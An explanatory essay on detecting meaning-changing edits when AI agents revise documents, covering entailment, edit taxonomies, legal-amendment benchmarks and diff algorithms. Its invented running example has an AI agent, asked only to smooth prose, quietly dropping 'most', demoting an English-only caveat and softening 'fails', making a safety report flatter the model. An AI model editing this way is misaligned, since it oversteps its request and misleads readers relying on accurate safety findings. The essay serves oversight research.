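# Making changes of meaning visible when AI agents edit documents

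## Edits, diffs and meaning

AI agents, programs built around a language model that can open and change files, now edit reports, policies, contracts and the instruction files that steer other AI systems. A person usually has to check their edits, and the standard tool for this is a diff, which displays the differences between the old text and the new. The diff shows which words changed, but the person still has to work out whether the document makes the same claims, with the same confidence and limits, and can easily get this wrong. Programmers faced a version of this problem decades ago, when they wanted to know what a change to a program did as well as which lines it touched.

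### How an agent edits a document

Anthropic's *Text editor tool* lets Claude models edit code and other text documents. The model first views the file, then sends a replacement command containing the file's name, the old text and the new text. The old text must match the file exactly, including spaces and indentation. The software running the model makes the swap and returns the result. In the last step Anthropic describes, the model explains what it found and changed.

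The replacement command has no field for the reason behind an edit or for its effect on the meaning. A person can learn about either only from the model's explanation or by comparing the old and new text.

How much of this a person sees depends on the product and its settings. Anthropic offers an add-in for Microsoft Word with a tracked changes mode, which shows the old text as a deletion and the new text as an insertion, and the user accepts or rejects each one. The add-in can also work through reviewers' comments, editing the passage under each comment and replying with a note on what it did. The design relies quite heavily on the reviewer, since Anthropic tells users to review every edit before accepting it and advises against sending final documents to clients without human review.

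Microsoft's Copilot edits the document in place. According to Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word*, the edits show up as tracked changes if the user has switched Track Changes on. Otherwise the user can undo them or go back to an earlier version, but must first notice that something is wrong. When Copilot draws on an organisation's own files and emails to edit a shared document, the user must confirm a preview before anything changes. Hendrich (2026), in *Copilot in Word*, announced word-level tracking that users can turn on from Copilot, aimed at legal, finance and compliance staff who work on contracts and policies. In *Agent Mode in Word for Enhanced document editing* (2025), Microsoft also promises a summary inside the document for the user to review.

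Agents that work on whole folders of files often show the user fewer of their changes. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has a manual mode that asks before most file edits. Another mode edits without asking, for people who prefer to look at a diff afterwards. In a third, auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the person. According to Anthropic, this model blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or appear to follow hostile instructions hidden in a file. A softened sentence in a report does not fit any of those descriptions well. Most new sessions now start in auto mode, so a user who does not look for the changes may see none of them.

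Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. People may find plans easier to object to because a plan describes in words what the agent intends to do, while a permission prompt shows a single action. Plans may also contain more that is worth rejecting. The figures come from coding and cover permissions of every sort, so they are weak evidence about prose.

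The reviewer has to check that the agent did what the user asked, and also catch any other changes in meaning, such as a claim that has become stronger or a condition that has been removed. These changes are harder to catch because nobody asked for them, so the reviewer doesn't know where to look.

### An example

Suppose a team has tested an AI model and written two sentences about the results. (The passage is invented.)

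> The model refused most harmful requests, but we tested it only in English. It fails in long conversations.

The team asks an agent to make the report read more smoothly, and the agent returns this:

> Although we tested it only in English, the model refused harmful requests. It may struggle in long conversations.

The new version is good English, arguably better than the old. It also differs in meaning in three places.

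The edit removes the word "most", which told the reader that some harmful requests got through. In the edited version, the model "refused harmful requests", and a reader will probably take that as a general fact about the model and expect it to refuse the next one too. The new sentence does not contain the word "all", but a reader deciding whether the model needs an extra filter is unlikely to parse it so carefully.

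The edit shifts emphasis from the caveat to the claim. In the original, the caveat that the team tested the model only in English comes last and qualifies what the reader has just read. The edited version puts the caveat in an opening "although" clause and ends the sentence with the claim about refusals. It keeps every word of "we tested it only in English", so a person checking for missing facts would find none. But the reader remembers the refusals and not the limits of the test.

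Finally, the edit changed "fails" to "may struggle". "May" makes the claim less certain, and "struggle" describes a milder problem than "fail". Someone building a product around long conversations would see "fails" as a reason to choose another model, but "may struggle" as a reason to test this one.

The agent was asked for smoother prose and had no new evidence about long conversations, so the decision about how strongly to word the result belonged to the people who ran the tests. The softer wording might be right, because "fails" was too strong if the team saw only two long conversations go wrong. All three changes also make the model look better. Each is small enough that a tired reviewer might let it through as a matter of style, but together they turn a rather worrying paragraph into a fairly reassuring one.

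### Terms

An *edit* is one coherent change to a text. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on revision, defines it as an insertion, deletion or substitution where the text is well formed both before and after, such as adding "in 1949" to "She died from an illness." Moves are worth counting too, since moving a sentence can matter as much as rewriting it. Counted this way, the example contains a deletion ("most"), a move (the caveat) and a replacement ("fails").

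A *diff* is a computed list of the differences between two versions of a text. The name comes from a Unix program that compares files line by line. A line diff compares whole lines, and a word diff compares single words. *Using the DIFF Command for Natural Language Processing* gives the example of comparing "I go to school." with "I go to university.", with one word on each line. The program marks "school." as deleted and "university." as added. It would mark a change from "begin" to "start" in the same way, even though the two words mean nearly the same thing. A *semantic diff* reports differences in meaning as well as wording.

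A *meaning-changing edit* is one that would lead a careful reader to believe, expect or do something different. A *cosmetic edit* changes the wording or layout but not the meaning, such as changing "tested it only in English" to "tested it in English only". Because the definition depends on the effect on the reader, an edit can change the meaning without adding or removing a fact, as moving the caveat does. A meaning-changing edit can also be an improvement, such as correcting a wrong figure.

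The *approved version* is the last version of a document that a person has checked and accepted. It matters because what a diff shows depends on which two versions it compares. If an agent rewrites a passage five times before anyone looks, a diff between the fourth and fifth rewrites can look harmless even when the passage is now very different from the approved version.

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer or a tool does. The *hit rate* is the share of meaning-changing edits that it flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of cosmetic edits that it wrongly flags. Suppose a document has 100 edits, 10 of which change the meaning. A reviewer who flags 7 of those 10, along with 9 of the 90 cosmetic ones, has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Even with a false-alarm rate that low, more than half of the reviewer's 16 flags are on cosmetic edits. Neither rate is much use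 without the other. An ordinary diff marks every edit, so if each mark were treated as a warning about meaning, the diff would have a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers distinguished changes of wording from changes of meaning before any software did. In 1981 Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte, who studied how people learn to write, published a scheme for sorting revisions. To compare writers of different skill, they applied it to six inexperienced students, six advanced students and six expert adults. Guislain (1988) quotes their definitions in *Revision*: surface changes "do not bring new information to a text or remove old information", while text-base changes add or delete content. The inexperienced students made mostly surface changes. Lan and colleagues count this as the earliest scheme in their survey, and several later ones, including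 some for Wikipedia and for academic papers, keep its main division.

The scheme is an imperfect fit for reviewing an agent's work. It counts changes of "modality", which includes words like "may", as surface changes, so someone applying it literally could put the "may" in "may struggle" in the same category as a spelling correction. This did little harm in a study of how people revise, but it matters more when a reviewer is deciding which edits are safe to skip.

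Programmers already had a tool that displayed changes, but it did not help sort them. Horwitz (1990), in *Identifying the Semantic and Textual Differences Between Two Versions of a Program*, objected that text comparison does not account for changes in a program's behaviour, and proposed a definition of semantic change that does. Roughly, a part of the new program counts as one if it has no counterpart in the old program, or if running the program might produce different values at that point.

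Horwitz's example is a short program that sets x to 0, sets x to 1 if some condition holds, copies x into y and prints y. If a programmer changes the 1 to a 2, a text comparison marks only that line. Horwitz's method also marks the next two lines, whose text is identical but which may now copy and print a different value. If the programmer instead renames x to "a" throughout, the text comparison marks every line containing the name, but Horwitz's method classes these changes as merely textual because the program still does the same thing. In prose, too, an edit can change the meaning of text elsewhere in the document. If someone narrows the definition of "harmful request" on page 2 of a report, a sentence about refusals on page 30 makes a weaker claim, even though its wording is the same.

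The term "semantic diff" dates back to at least 1994, when Jackson and Ladd's *Semantic Diff* used it as the name of a tool. The tool compares two versions of a procedure, a self-contained piece of a program, and summarises how their observable behaviour differs, meaning which inputs now lead to which outputs. Renaming a local variable does not change that behaviour, so it does not appear in the report. Jackson and Ladd tried the method on changes to a large real-time system and found it practical, though they called the experiment preliminary. The approach did not spread quickly. Two decades later, *CDDiff* (2014), a paper on comparing diagrams of software, lists only a few studies of semantic differencing between programs.

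Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design, came up with the same phrase in a short note, *Semantic Diff* (Fowler, 2004). He called ordinary diffs "rather dumb" and asked readers whether the alternative already had an accepted name. His example was a standard tidying operation in which a tool moves lines of code into their own unit. The diff shows the changed text but not that the programmer carried out one familiar operation. Fowler wanted a diff to recover the purpose of a change, whereas Jackson and Ladd had asked about its effect.

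When an agent edits prose, the effect of an edit seems more important than its purpose. The edit in the example was meant to make the paragraph read better. A tool that correctly identified this purpose would have given a true and reassuring report without revealing the damage the edit did.

### Why prose is harder than code

A programming language has a formal grammar, so software can parse a program's text into a definite structure and compare structures instead of strings of characters. English has grammar too, but a sentence often allows more than one reading, and which one a reader settles on depends on the surrounding text and what they already know.

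A computer can also run a program, so the "different values at that point" in Horwitz's definition can in principle be observed. Another of Horwitz's examples moves the line that sets x to 0 so that it runs only when the condition fails. The moved line counts as a semantic change, but the program still prints the same y in every case, and the method can establish that the later lines are unaffected. The agent moved a caveat in a document, which has no printed output to compare. The nearest equivalent is what a reader comes to believe, and that differs between readers. A lawyer may pause at "may struggle" where an engineer reads past it. Programmers also write tests that fail when a program's behaviour changes, but few reports come with tests that would detect the loss of a word such as "most".

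Even for code, Horwitz notes, the exact problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can always determine precisely which parts of a program have changed in behaviour. The method therefore uses a safe approximation, which has a hit rate of 100% but may raise false alarms. It does this only for a very small language, with simple variables, assignments, conditions, loops and output statements.

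Nobody has a comparable guarantee for prose. Software can now compare two passages of English with a language model, and Lan and colleagues report that models which read the old and new text together capture the point of an edit better than earlier methods built on hand-designed features. But the model's output is closer to a second reader's opinion than to a proof. A model may flag a harmless synonym and overlook the missing "most" in the same paragraph.

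## Which edits change the meaning of a text

In the passage about refusals, the agent removed a quantity, moved a caveat and softened a claim. Edits can change meaning in other ways too. The table lists the main kinds of change, each with a pair of example sentences invented for the same sort of report.

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The model fails in long conversations. | The model may fail in long conversations. |
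| Scope or quantity | The model refused most harmful requests. | The model refused harmful requests. |
| Causal strength | Refusals fell after the update. | Refusals fell because of the update. |
| Obligation | The vendor shall report every failure. | The vendor may report every failure. |
| Negation | The model is not ready for release. | The model is now ready for release. |
| Attribution | The vendor claims that the model is safe. | The model is safe. |
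| Omission of a caveat | The model refused most harmful requests, but we tested it only in English. | The model refused most harmful requests. |
| Emphasis or order | The model refused most harmful requests, but we tested it only in English. | Although we tested it only in English, the model refused most harmful requests. |
| Overall stance | The results are mixed, and we advise against release. | The results are mixed, but we see no bar to release. |
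| New information | We tested it only in English. | We tested it only in English, on 400 requests. |

The kinds of edit in the table overlap. For instance, dropping the English-only caveat also widens the scope of the claim. A change of stance often runs through a whole document in dozens of small word choices, so it is harder to spot than its single line in the table makes it look. New information belongs in the table because someone has to check that it is true, for example that the team sent 400 requests.

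### The entailment test

One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. To test an edit, a reviewer can ask whether either version could be true while the other is false. If not, each version entails the other and the edit has not changed the stated content.

Dropping "most" from "the model refused most harmful requests" fails the test on either reading of the edited sentence. If "the model refused harmful requests" covers all such requests, it is false of a model that refused 90 out of 100. The original is true of that model, so it does not entail the edited version. Read very literally, the edited sentence only requires the model to have refused some harmful requests. It would then be true of a model that refused 5 out of 100, while the original would be false, so the edited version does not entail the original.

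The softened claim also fails the test, but only in one direction. If a model fails in long conversations, it follows that it may struggle in them, but a model that may struggle won't necessarily fail. When only the old version entails the new one, the edit has weakened a claim or left something out, and when the entailment holds only in the other direction, the edit has strengthened a claim or added something.

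Nine of the ten pairs in the table fail the test in at least one direction. The exception is the pair for emphasis. Its two sentences are true for exactly the same sets of results, so moving the caveat passes the test in both directions.

Researchers who build software to recognise entailment use a looser definition. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, count one text as entailing another if a person who reads and trusts the first would infer that the second is most likely true. They treat a paraphrase as entailment in both directions. In logical notation, with T and H for the two texts and B for the background knowledge that readers share, T entails H when

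(T ∧ B) ⊨ H

which means that T and B together guarantee H. "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails "Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci", provided that B includes the fact that whatever someone paints is their work. The reverse does not hold in general, because a work can also be a symphony.

In practice, it isn't always clear which knowledge belongs in the formula's B, and two phrases may mean the same to a specialist but not to a newcomer. The words "most likely" also set a rather loose standard. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis give an example of a shortened sentence, which they treat as entailed by the original. The original is a news sentence reporting someone's statement that a mother superior would attend a hearing on Friday, and a human editor cut it to say only that she would attend. Treating the short version as entailed is reasonable for a reader who trusts the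 news report, but the edit removed "he said". A reviewer would need the stricter test in a document that sets a vendor's claims beside a team's own results.

People are looser still when asked whether two sentences mean the same thing. Gold et al. (2019), in *Annotating and analyzing the interactions between meaning relations*, had people label 520 pairs of sentences and found that paraphrase and two-way entailment were not always the same. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) reports that, of the pairs people called paraphrases, 28% had entailment in one direction only and 8% had none. In one pair, the first sentence was about getting something and the second about having a higher chance of getting it. People accepted these as having the same meaning, although a reviewer ought to catch such a change of certainty. An instruction to "keep the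 meaning" therefore probably leaves an editor, human or machine, more room to change the text than the person giving it intends.

### What readers infer

Emphasis passes the entailment test because it depends on what readers infer from a writer's phrasing. In logic, "A and B" is equivalent to "B and A", but "she read the contract and signed it" leaves a different impression from "she signed the contract and read it". *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) describes how the philosopher Paul Grice explained such differences without giving ordinary connecting words a logic of their own. In his account, speakers and hearers share maxims of sensible conversation, and hearers use them to infer more than the words literally mean. Such an inference is called an *implicature*.

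One sign of an implicature is that the writer can cancel it without contradiction. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025), a study of what language models infer from connecting words, gives the sentence "Although I love tall buildings, I prefer Austin to New York." A reader will suspect that Austin has no tall buildings, but the writer can cancel this inference by adding that Austin has some, just fewer than New York. If the property doesn't come in degrees, *WUGNECTIVES* treats the inference as an entailment, at least on the most natural reading.

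The agent's version of the caveat works like the Austin sentence. "Although we tested it only in English, the model refused most harmful requests" suggests that the English-only testing is a minor concession before the main point. This suggestion is an implicature, because the writer could add "and the English-only testing is the bigger issue" without contradiction. The agent added nothing like that, so readers will draw the inference.

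Edits can also change what a text takes for granted. If an agent turns "we will check whether the filter works" into "we will check how well the filter works", the new sentence assumes that the filter works at least somewhat. Linguists call such an assumption a *presupposition*. In simple sentences, a careful reviewer can find it with the entailment test, since the sentence only makes sense if the assumption is true. "If" clauses make this harder. *Let's CONFER* (2025) uses the example "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit", which takes for granted only that John has a wetsuit if he is a diver. Someone reading quickly could easily conclude that John owns one.

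An edit that fails the entailment test has changed the meaning, but one that passes may have changed it too. The reviewer still has to ask what the new order and wording would lead a reader to expect.

### Classifications of edit intentions

Researchers who study revision have mostly sorted edits by the editor's goal, which they call the *edit intention*. Lan and colleagues' survey describes a typical scheme, in which surface edits fix grammar or formatting, and meaning-changing edits add information, correct or support facts, or simplify the text. Some schemes are flat lists. Others have two or three levels, often with the split between surface and meaning at the top and the type of operation, such as addition or deletion, at the bottom.

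The middle level of Faigley and Witte's 1981 scheme divides meaning changes by whether they would alter a summary of the text, a distinction reviewers might find useful. A one-line summary of the original passage might be "refuses most harmful requests in English but fails in long conversations". A reader of the edited version would not write that summary, so the agent's edits belong in the more serious group.

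Reusing one of these schemes, along with the thousands of edits that people have already labelled with it, is difficult because of how the categories are defined. *UNIT* (Lan, Aljebreen and Dragut, 2025) compared 24 schemes with 232 categories between them and found that only 58.6% of the categories had both a definition and an example. One scheme's "Style and Readability" category has neither, and could cover changes of tone or the use of bold type. In another scheme, "Clarification" means explaining a fact or meaning, while in a third, "Clarity" means making the text more formal, concise and readable.

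Schemes differ on whether some kinds of edit change the meaning. Simplifying a text counts as a meaning change in the survey's typical scheme, but *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (Du, Raheja and colleagues, 2022) puts edits that make a text more concise under "clarity", one of its categories for edits that preserve meaning. An edit's label can also depend on the unit of text. *Re3* (2024) points out that extending a sentence looks like an addition to someone labelling phrases and like a modification to someone labelling whole sentences. A program trained on one set of labels may therefore learn a distinction that another set does not contain.

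Du and colleagues' examples show what can go wrong when a reviewer relies on such labels. Du and colleagues define a meaning change as updating or adding information. In one example, a paper claimed that its method worked for any language, and a revision added that the method had so far been applied to Brazilian Portuguese. That edit is labelled "meaning-changed". The next version moved the caveat into brackets, starting with "although", and that edit is labelled "clarity". This second edit is almost the same as the one the agent made to the English-only caveat. Another example joins "She works hard" and "she is successful" with "therefore". Du and colleagues classify this as an improvement in coherence, but the new sentence adds the claim that she is successful because she works hard.

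The labels reasonably describe what the editors wanted to do. But each edit usually gets only one label, so an edit that makes a sentence smoother and also makes its claim stronger can't be labeled as doing both.

People also find the labels hard to apply. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, Du and colleagues' crowd workers scored 0.36, which rose to 0.50 after linguists relabelled the disputed edits. The classifier they trained found 69% of the meaning changes in its test set, but more than half of the edits it flagged as meaning changes belonged in other categories. Language models have improved greatly since 2022, but one trained on the same labels would still learn to label the bracketed caveat "clarity".

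Lan, Aljebreen and Dragut tried to fix the definitions by merging all 24 schemes into one and adding the missing examples. Three trained annotators used the merged scheme on edits from two existing datasets. Their agreement was slightly higher than with the first dataset's own scheme (0.40 against 0.37), and clearly higher than with a recent competing scheme on the second (0.41 against 0.29). Clearer definitions seem to help, but the annotators still disagreed a lot.

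### Amendments to laws

In a legal document, a one-word edit can create or remove a duty. If "shall" becomes "may", the vendor in the table no longer has to report anything.

In *RegTrack*, Yu, Li and Ostarek (2026) built a test for software that sorts amendments. They matched 4,772 provisions across successive versions of six European Union laws, mostly on emissions, transport and the environment. Most provisions were identical, 880 were new or deleted, and 347 had altered text. Of the 347 alterations, 266 changed the legal meaning, 71 only reworded the provision and 10 only updated a reference to another law.

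To separate rewording from changes of meaning, the annotators used what Yu and colleagues call the Compliance Impact Rule. An amendment changes the meaning only if it requires a manufacturer to change its behaviour or reporting. One amendment spelled out "SMEs" as "small and medium-sized enterprises" and replaced the old name of the EU's emissions trading scheme with its current one, which looks substantial but changes nobody's duties. Another amendment kept most of the words in a sentence about the obligations of aircraft operators and other operators, but rearranged them and added shipping companies to the list, so the sentence now covers another industry.

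The annotators' agreement was 0.93, on a scale similar to the one above. This is much higher than in the studies of edit intentions, but the comparison makes the rule look more reliable than it is, because most of the provisions were identical in both versions and the annotators saw a label suggested by a simple program before choosing their own.

DeepSeek-V3.2, the best language model in the test, scored 91.6% at sorting changes by type when given the old and new text of a provision. This score combines how many cases of each type the model finds with how often it is right when it names that type, and weights rare and common types equally. The model scored 97% on changes of legal meaning alone. The scores for rewording and references are less reliable because there were so few examples.

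When the models also had to find the matching provision in the other version, scores fell sharply. DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped to 56.8%, and the best system of any kind reached 60.0%. When a provision had been deleted, DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly reported that there was no match only 39% of the time. Newer models would probably do better. But a dropped caveat is also a deletion, and a tool that matches it to a similar sentence elsewhere in the document could miss the loss.

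*NitiBench+* (2026) offers some evidence that the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it changes a text's meaning. It tested 13 language models on questions from Thai court decisions, giving them either the law as it stood on the day of the decision or the current text, and graded the answers from 0 to 10. In 759 cases, lawmakers had amended the relevant sections since the decision. Using the current text in these cases lowered scores by 0.45 points on average if the amendment had changed the rule that decided the answer, but did not lower them if it had changed only the wording, even extensively.

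*NitiBench+* concludes that the size of an edit does not predict how much it lowers scores. This seems slightly too strong, since in the same data larger amendments tended to lower scores more (a correlation of 0.35), and changes of rule were usually larger than changes of wording. But small changes of rule, those below the median size, still lowered scores by 0.21 points, and a reviewer who skipped small edits would miss them.

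One of these amendments changed a section of Thailand's bankruptcy law that protected people who had bought property in good faith from the effects of "the two preceding sections". The amended text replaced those words with "Section 115", which removed buyers' protection from the effects of Section 114, even though the edit looks like a routine correction to a cross-reference. Yu and colleagues' guidelines count a new reference as a change of meaning if it alters an obligation, but a reviewer has to look up the sections to tell whether it does.

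### Whether there is a line to draw

Some would object that no sharp line separates cosmetic edits from those that change meaning. In an example from Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, "Wonderworks Ltd. constructed the new bridge" means that the bridge is finished, but "Wonderworks Ltd. is the constructor of the new bridge" might describe a company that is still building it. Most people would accept the two sentences as equivalent, and research on paraphrase usually ignores the difference. If even this pair differs in meaning, perhaps every edit changes the meaning a little.

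The disagreement between readers supports the objection. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) lists reasons why people disagree about entailment: words have more than one sense, readers draw different implicatures and bring different assumptions, and some inferences are only probable. Readers also differ in how much doubt they hear in a word like "may". More careful instructions would settle some of these disagreements, but others come from the language itself.

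The objection seems right about meaning in general, but a reviewer only needs to know whether an edit changes the meaning for a particular kind of reader with a particular purpose. A bank that pays the builder on completion needs to know whether the bridge is finished, but someone looking up which company got the contract doesn't. The Compliance Impact Rule takes the manufacturer as the reader and compliance as the purpose. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of questions about German law, instead uses a checklist, counting an amendment as substantive if it changes things like rights, obligations, deadlines or amounts. The checklist is quicker to apply, but it also assumes a reader who cares about those things.

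Whether an edit changes the meaning of a text can depend on the reader. *NitiBench+* includes a Thai rule that on divorce the marital property is divided equally between "the man and the woman". An amendment replaced that phrase with "each spouse". The question in that case was whether two plots of land should be split in half, and both versions give the same answer, so the amendment counts as a change of wording only. For two women getting divorced, the new words could decide whether the rule applies to them.

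This means someone has to choose the reader before the review starts, and many documents have several. A sensible default is the reader who would lose most from a wrong impression. For the passage about refusals, that is probably the person building a product around long conversations, for whom "may struggle" is clearly a change of meaning. This stricter standard will also flag some edits that most readers would consider harmless, and if there are too many of those, the reviewer may start ignoring the flags.

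## How standard diffs are computed and what they fail to show

Most reviewers rely on a diff to find edits before judging whether they change the meaning. A diff program splits both versions into units, such as lines or words, and finds the longest series of units that occurs in both versions in the same order. It treats that series as unchanged, everything else in the old version as deleted, and everything else in the new version as inserted.

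### The longest common subsequence

Computer scientists call this series the *longest common subsequence*. Its units must appear in the same order in both texts but need not be adjacent. *The String-to-String Correction Problem with Block Moves* (Tichy, 1983) gives the example of "shanghai" and "sakhalin", whose longest common subsequence is "sahai".

Hunt and McIlroy (1976), in *An Algorithm for Differential File Comparison*, the paper on the original Unix diff program, give a simple way to find one. Let P(i, j) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i units of the old text and the first j units of the new text. If i or j is 0, P is 0. Otherwise:

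- if unit i of the old text is the same as unit j of the new text, P(i, j) = P(i−1, j−1) + 1
- if not, P(i, j) is the larger of P(i−1, j) and P(i, j−1)

In the passage about refusals, the agent changed "It fails in long conversations" to "It may struggle in long conversations". With the old words down the side and the new words across the top, the rule gives this grid:

| | it | may | struggle | in | long | conversations |
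|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| fails | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| long | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| conversations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The last cell gives a length of 4. Tracing back from it recovers the words "it", "in", "long" and "conversations", so the diff deletes "fails" and inserts "may" and "struggle".

Filling in every cell is slow for long texts, since comparing two 10,000-word documents takes 100 million cells. *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations* (Myers, 1986) presents an algorithm that skips most of them when the two versions are similar. Git, which most programmers use to track versions, still uses this algorithm by default.

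Myers treats the problem as finding a route across a grid, from the start of both texts to the end of both. One kind of step deletes an old word and another inserts a new one. A diagonal step keeps a word, and is possible only where the two texts match. Diagonal steps cost nothing, so the cheapest route is the one with the fewest deletions and insertions. The algorithm works out how far it can get with no edits, then with one, then with two, and so on. At each stage it remembers only the furthest point it has reached on each diagonal line of the grid. For the sentence above, it goes like this:

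1. With no edits, "it" matches "it". The next words, "fails" and "may", do not match.
2. With one edit, the algorithm can delete "fails" or insert "may". Neither leads to a match.
3. With two edits, it can delete "fails" and "in", insert "may" and "struggle", or delete "fails" and insert "may". The next words still differ in each case.
4. With three edits, it can delete "fails" and insert both "may" and "struggle". Now "in" meets "in", the last three words all match, and the route reaches the end.

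The running time grows roughly with the length of the texts times the number of edits. Myers compared two files of 1.5 million bytes, with more than 500 differences, in under two minutes on a 1980s computer.

### A word diff of the example

The full passage has 18 words in each version, ignoring case and punctuation. A word diff of it looks like this, with deletions struck through and insertions in bold:

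> ~~The model refused most harmful requests, but~~ **Although** we tested it only in English**, the model refused harmful requests**. It ~~fails~~ **may struggle** in long conversations.

The longest common subsequence has 10 words: "we tested it only in English", then "it", then "in long conversations". Three of the new version's 18 words, "although", "may" and "struggle", do not occur in the old version, which leaves 15. The agent also swapped the clauses about refusals and English. A common subsequence has to keep its words in order, so it cannot use words from both clauses. Dropping the five words about refusals leaves 10, and dropping the six about English leaves 9.

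Myers gives the number of edits as D = N + M − 2L, where N and M are the lengths of the two versions and L is the length of their longest common subsequence. Here the diff has 8 deletions and 8 insertions (D = 18 + 18 − 20 = 16).

This diff is correct, but it doesn't show clearly what the agent did. The clause about refusals appears once as deleted and once as inserted. The word "most" is inside a struck-through run of seven words and isn't marked separately, so a reviewer can find its loss only by comparing the two clauses word by word. A reviewer who sees what looks like the same clause deleted in one place and inserted in another will probably conclude that it moved, and read on.

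The diff does not mark the caveat about English, although its new position is one of the three changes in meaning. The algorithm had to treat one of the two clauses as fixed, and it kept the caveat fixed because that clause is one word longer.

If the caveat had been shorter, say "we used only English" in both versions, the clause about refusals would have been the longer of the two. The diff would then have kept that clause in place and marked "most" as a separate deletion, which is much easier to notice. How clearly the reviewer sees that "most" is missing therefore depends on the number of words in a different clause.

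### Lines, words and sentences

The unit of comparison also affects what a reviewer sees. Line diffs suit code, where a line is usually a single instruction. In prose, line breaks are often unrelated to the content. Many editors store a whole paragraph as one line, so a line diff of the example would mark all 18 words of the old version as deleted and all 18 words of the new version as inserted. It would do the same if the agent had changed a single comma.

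Breaking paragraphs into short lines does not solve the problem, because an edit near the top can shift every later line break. End Point Dev (2022) shows a paragraph in which only two words changed, but the line diff also marked many lines where only the wrapping differed. The article's solution is wdiff, a program that François Pinard wrote in 1992 to compare words instead of lines.

Git's word diff splits text at spaces by default, so "English." and "English," count as different words, and so do "The" and "the". Under that rule, the longest common subsequence in the example shrinks from 10 words to 9, and the diff has two more marks because a full stop became a comma.

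A character-level diff shows small changes precisely but produces accidental matches. For example, a diff of "fails" and "may struggle" would keep the "a" and one other letter as unchanged text. Some programs clean up such matches afterwards, including the library documented in Docs.rs' *Dissimilar*, which is based on code that Google built in 2006 for Google Docs. The page calls this step "semantic cleanup", but the aim is to make the diff easier to read, and the library does not compare what the two texts mean.

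A diff can compare whole sentences, which seem a natural unit for prose because each usually makes a complete claim. In the example, this would again mark everything, because neither sentence survived intact. A sentence diff also works badly when an editor joins sentences. Suppose an agent used "though" to join "The model refused most harmful requests" and "We tested it only in English". A sentence diff would show two sentences deleted and one inserted, while a word diff would show only "though" inserted.

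Human authors do not seem to split or merge sentences often. Jiang, Xu and Stevens (2022) matched sentences across successive versions of 751 scientific papers. They found 17,755 sentences rewritten one for one, but only 378 splits, 269 merges and 142 cases where several sentences became several others. An agent told to make a report flow may well merge sentences more often than human authors do.

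No choice of unit helps much with a full rewrite. The example passage could become "In most cases the system declined dangerous prompts. Every test used English, and the system breaks down in extended chats." Most readers would think this means roughly the same as the original. Yet the longest common subsequence has only three words, such as "most", "English" and "in", so a word diff deletes 15 words and inserts 17. If the rewrite had also dropped the sentence about English, the diff would still have shown a long run of deletions followed by a long run of insertions. The reviewer would have to read both versions in full.

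### Moved text

Hunt and McIlroy's program has operations only for deleting, changing and appending text, so a moved passage shows up as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another.

Tichy objected in 1983 that diffs based on the longest common subsequence don't recognize moved text. If "abcde" becomes "deabc", the longest common subsequence is "abc", so the diff reports "de" as removed and added again. Tichy's alternative allows *block moves*. It starts at the beginning of the new text, finds the longest run from there that also occurs anywhere in the old text, records that run as a copy, and continues from where the run ends. If the next unit doesn't occur in the old text, the method records it as new. Tichy proved that this procedure covers the reusable text with the fewest possible blocks.

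Applied word by word to the example, the method copies "we tested it only in English", "the model refused", "harmful requests", "it" and "in long conversations". It adds only "although", "may" and "struggle", and the old words "most", "but" and "fails" are missing from the new version. Those six words show the changes in meaning far better than the 16 marks of the ordinary word diff. The break between "refused" and "harmful" falls where "most" used to be.

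Block moves did not become standard, perhaps partly because Tichy was mainly trying to save storage space by keeping each new version of a file as a list of changes. Tichy tried the method on 1,400 pairs of files, almost all of them program code, and the lists were only slightly smaller than with ordinary diffs. Tichy concluded that blocks did not move often enough in program text to save much space. We can learn little from this result about prose, or about how much easier diffs with block moves would be to review.

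Git can colour moved text differently, but the option is off by default and works only on whole lines. If a paragraph is stored as one line, a clause that moves within it, as the caveat did, is not coloured as moved.

### Aligning text by meaning

Another approach is to match the two versions by meaning. Lan and colleagues' survey describes the usual process, in which software splits each version into paragraphs or sentences, works out which old unit corresponds to which new one, and compares the matched units to find the edits.

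Lan and colleagues contrast an ordinary diff with *span alignment*, which pairs words and phrases of similar meaning. In their example, an author replaced "went on to conduct" with "performed". The ordinary diff treats the old phrase as one deletion and does not connect it to the new word. Span alignment pairs "conduct" with "performed", so it reports only "went on to" as deleted. It also pairs "simulations" with "experiments", which the ordinary diff does not.

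Jiang and colleagues took language models trained to match words between sentences and trained them further on edits that people had marked by hand. Unmatched old words counted as deletions, unmatched new words as insertions, and matched words that differed as substitutions. On 200 pairs of sentences from scientific papers, the models scored about 88 out of 100 for finding the same edits as the human annotators, with both missed and wrong edits lowering the score. Latexdiff, an ordinary diff program for scientific papers, scored 75. It labelled 59% of its edits as substitutions, and these averaged nearly five words, because it combined neighbouring deletions and insertions even when they were unrelated.

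In the example, a good aligner should pair the two clauses about refusals, which would leave "most" as a separate deletion. It might also pair "fails" with "struggle", but someone still has to decide whether "struggle" is weaker. A tool that hid paired words as rewording would hide the change that matters to the person building a product around long conversations. Methods that score how much the meaning differs are meant to help with that judgment.

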